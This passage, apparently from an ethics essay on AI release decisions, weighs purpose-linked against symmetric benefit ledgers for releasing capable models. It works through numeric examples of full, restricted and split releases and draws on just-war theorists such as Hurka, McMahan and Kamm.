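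Counting the company's losses need not lead to a reckless release either. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory that can release a new model publicly, withhold it, or give it to defenders first. The laboratory's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus what the laboratory loses by delaying public release. Defenders have to find a flaw, build and test a patch, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and write a working attack, or work backwards from the patch.

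Giving both sides the new model at once therefore leaves the attackers with their shorter route. Withholding it from both keeps them equal at the older level. Giving defenders early access makes them temporarily more capable than attackers, so they have time to protect their systems. Landolt and colleagues find that this option is best for both the defenders and the laboratory across the range of estimates they tested. They also cite Mozilla's use of Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release.

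The estimates of AI ability come from a panel of language models answering as experts, which could all make the same mistakes. The analysis also covers only cybersecurity, so it leaves out most incidental benefits. Still, it shows that a restricted release can look attractive even when commercial losses are counted.

### The same benefit under another name

Critics of the purpose-linked ledger object that a benefit is equally good for the person who receives it whatever the developer intended. If full release of the cyber-defence model brought 500 units of incidental medical benefit instead of 50, it would score 520 on the symmetric ledger but still −20 on the purpose-linked one, which the patients it helped cure would have good reason to find absurd.

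The best reply is that the developer should make medicine one of the purposes. If a reviewer accepted that aim, P would rise to 560 and full release would pass easily. The developer would have to show that the medical benefits were likely and that researchers couldn't get most of them through restricted access. Read this way, the rule still counts most large, predictable benefits but prevents a developer from relying on vague hopes.

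This reply makes the rule more reasonable but weakens its moral basis. If the developer can count any important benefit by naming it beforehand, the decision depends on the evidence and the search for safer alternatives, and a reviewer could require both without asking about purpose. The reply also mostly leaves out benefits that nobody can name in advance, even though past experience may show that users will find some.

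Defenders can also argue that causing harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit. Many people accept this, but it only justifies giving harm more weight, which doesn't require ignoring incidental benefits. If harm counts double, the original full release scores 150 − 160 = −10, while the version with 500 units of medical benefit scores 600 − 160 = 440. The developer becomes more cautious, but a large medical benefit can still outweigh the harm.

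### When everyone affected prefers release

Suppose the entertainment model affects only its 1,000 users and its developer. Each user expects 0.03 units of enjoyment and 0.005 units of harm, perhaps from lost sleep. All the users understand the risk and want the model, and the developer wants to sell it. The purpose-linked ledger still forbids the release, which makes everyone affected worse off by their own standards.

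A defender of the rule could exclude harms that informed adults accept for themselves. H would then be 0, but the model would still fail the test as written, because P is also 0 and P − H must be greater than 0. The rule would need an explicit exception for releases that benefit everyone affected. McMahan's account of harm offers a reason for one. When judging whether harm is proportionate, he compares what happens to a person with what would have happened otherwise, so an act that leaves her better off overall can count as causing no relevant harm.

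Real releases seldom affect only willing users. If the 5 units of harm instead fall on strangers who see fake videos made with the model, those strangers are harmed for other people's amusement, and the purpose-linked ledger's result is easier to defend. It is still strict, because societies routinely allow concerts, fireworks and pleasure driving, which also impose small risks on people who don't take part. On Hansson's approach, such risks can be fair if everyone enjoys a similar freedom.

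### Broad purposes and models with many uses

Whoever words the purpose can change the result. Suppose the developer of the cyber-defence model describes its aim as "helping people with useful tasks". All of I becomes purpose-linked, so full release scores 110 − 80 = 30 and restricted release scores 50 − 15 = 35. Restricted release still wins, but only by 5. The rule now excludes only C, the developer's own gains. The developer could try to include C by also naming "funding safe AI" as an aim. If that worked, full release would win by 70 to 45. The entertainment model would pass by 25 if a reviewer accepted enjoyment as a purpose.

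An opponent of a release could exploit the wording in the other direction. If a regulator counted only the protection of hospitals, P might fall to 20 for full release and 14 for restricted release. The scores would then be −60 and −1, and the regulator could block both releases.

An independent reviewer can limit this manipulation by fixing the purpose before anyone estimates the benefits, as regulators do for medicines. But a general model's purpose is harder to identify than a drug's. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists four broad kinds of benefit from releasing weights: outside scrutiny, AI research, wider adoption and innovation, and a wider spread of power. A university, a start-up and a small country could each give a different reason for the same release. Similarly, Ziosi and colleagues note that safety engineering methods mostly assume a system with a bounded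 use. In one method, engineers list ways a system could depart from its intended design, which is hard to do when people can use the system for almost anything.

Suppose the 110 units of benefit to users come equally from ten fields, 11 from each, and H is 80. If the developer names seven fields as its purpose, the model fails by 3. If it names eight, the same model, with the same users, passes by 8.

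Defenders can answer by treating different versions of a model as separate releases. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the public a safeguarded model while reserving advanced cyber functions for approved users. In the worked example, a split release like this might have P = 45, I = 50, C = 35 and H = 25. It scores 105 on the symmetric ledger, far more than either other option, but only 20 on the purpose-linked ledger. That is 10 less than restricted release, because the public version adds 10 units of harm and no cyber defence.

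If the public version counts as a separate release whose purpose is to help with everyday work, its 45 extra units of incidental benefit become purpose-linked and it passes by 35. This is probably the best way to apply the rule to a general-purpose model, but it works only if safeguards can separate the dangerous functions from the useful ones. If the weights are downloadable, anyone who can remove the safeguards can restore the dangerous functions.

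### How far a release resembles a war

To judge wars, in which armies deliberately kill people, Hurka developed the restriction on which benefits count. An AI developer doesn't aim to kill anyone, and most of the harm from a release depends on other people's choices. Defenders of applying the restriction to AI can reply that it also covers harm an army causes as a side effect, including the deaths of bystanders, and that a developer can foresee misuse. These similarities make the comparison useful, though several differences remain.

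The people harmed by an AI release may all have done nothing wrong. A hospital patient or fraud victim is in the position of a bystander in war, so on McMahan's view incidental benefits could help justify the harm if the total good were substantially greater.

This requirement resembles the harm-weighted rule more than the purpose-linked ledger. If "substantially greater" means at least twice as great, full release of the cyber-defence model fails by 10, while the restricted release and the entertainment model each pass by 30. McMahan would also exclude some trivial benefits when lives are at stake, which this formula does not do.

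Kamm's account of incidental benefits falls between Hurka's and McMahan's. Suppose restricted access is technically impossible, so the developer must choose between full release and no release. Full release causes 20 more units of harm than its purpose-linked benefits can justify. By analogy with Kamm's examples, 50 units of incidental medical benefit might justify the extra harm, because the developer can't achieve its purpose without causing it. But if restricted release can achieve most of the purpose, the developer may not cause another 65 units of harm mainly to obtain incidental benefits. Hurka's restriction would forbid full release in both situations, so Kamm's view is more flexible when access can't be restricted. It still wouldn't justify the extra harm if the only extra benefit were profit.

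A country that starts a major war knows that it will kill people, while a release might kill nobody. Expected harm accounts for that difference, but people's judgements about Hurka's recession example may depend on the deaths being certain. A government that builds a road knows that traffic may kill some pedestrians, yet most people think faster deliveries and new jobs can help justify the road. The more a release resembles road-building, the weaker the case for ignoring economic benefits to the public, but a model that could help someone start a pandemic is much closer to war.

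Other differences make the rule more attractive for companies than for states. An elected government can claim some authority to impose risks on its citizens and may answer to them at the next election, but a developer has no such mandate from people around the world. The economic benefits also go to different people. Ending a recession, which Hurka excludes as a benefit, could help millions of unemployed workers, while C goes to the company making the decision. Someone could reject Hurka's example because it ignores the unemployed and still think a company's profit shouldn't justify harm to strangers.

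### Three milder rules

A developer could keep part of the purpose-linked rule without excluding every incidental benefit. One option is to exclude only the developer's own gains (C), which gives P + I − H. Another is to exclude C and discount incidental benefits. With a discount of one-half, the formula is P + 0.5I − H. The table compares these options with the original rules.

| Rule | Full | Restricted | Split | Entertainment |
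|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric ledger | 70 | 45 | 105 | 35 |
| Purpose-linked ledger | −20 | 30 | 20 | −5 |
| Harm weight of 2 | −10 | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| Own gains excluded | 30 | 35 | 70 | 25 |
| Own gains excluded, incidental benefits halved | 5 | 32.5 | 45 | 10 |

Excluding only the developer's own gains fits the argument about consent, since the people at risk don't receive those gains. It also avoids most disputes about purpose, because the developer doesn't have to decide whether a cure was incidental. Under this rule, the split release wins and the entertainment model passes. But the rule sets no limit on how much amusement can offset deaths. If the split release were unavailable and full release brought another 10 units of entertainment, full release would beat restricted release by 40 to 35, despite causing 65 more units of harm.

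Discounting incidental benefits reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because enough entertainment can still outweigh any harm. Some results also depend on the size of the discount. The entertainment model passes if incidental benefits count for more than one-sixth of their value, and the split release beats the restricted one if they count for more than two-ninths. No obvious principle determines the right fraction. Choosing a low one because incidental benefits are uncertain would discount them twice, since their expected value already accounts for that uncertainty.

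A third option is to apply the purpose restriction only to grave harms, such as deaths and serious injuries. To pass, a release's purpose-linked benefits must at least equal its grave harms, and its total benefits must exceed its total harms. Suppose grave harms make up 65 of the 80 units of harm for full release, 12 of the 15 for restricted release, 20 of the 25 for the split release, and none for the entertainment model. Full release fails because it has only 60 units of purpose-linked benefit. The other three pass, and the developer can choose the split release because it has the highest total.

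This option comes closest to the intuition behind Hurka's examples, that economic gains can't justify killing. It also lets ordinary benefits count against ordinary harms. But almost every widely used model has a tiny chance of contributing to a death. If the entertainment model's expected grave harm were even 0.01 units, the model would fail, because its P is 0. The rule would therefore need a threshold of grave risk below which the restriction didn't apply.

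It would also have to deal with incidental benefits that save lives. If the developer compared grave harms with all benefits that prevent comparable harms, whatever their purpose, the 30 units of medical benefit from full release would count. Full release would then pass the first test by 90 to 65. It would also pass the second test, by 110 to 80, with the developer's own gains excluded. The developer should still choose the split release, which scores 70 compared with 30 for full release when every benefit except the developer's own gains counts.
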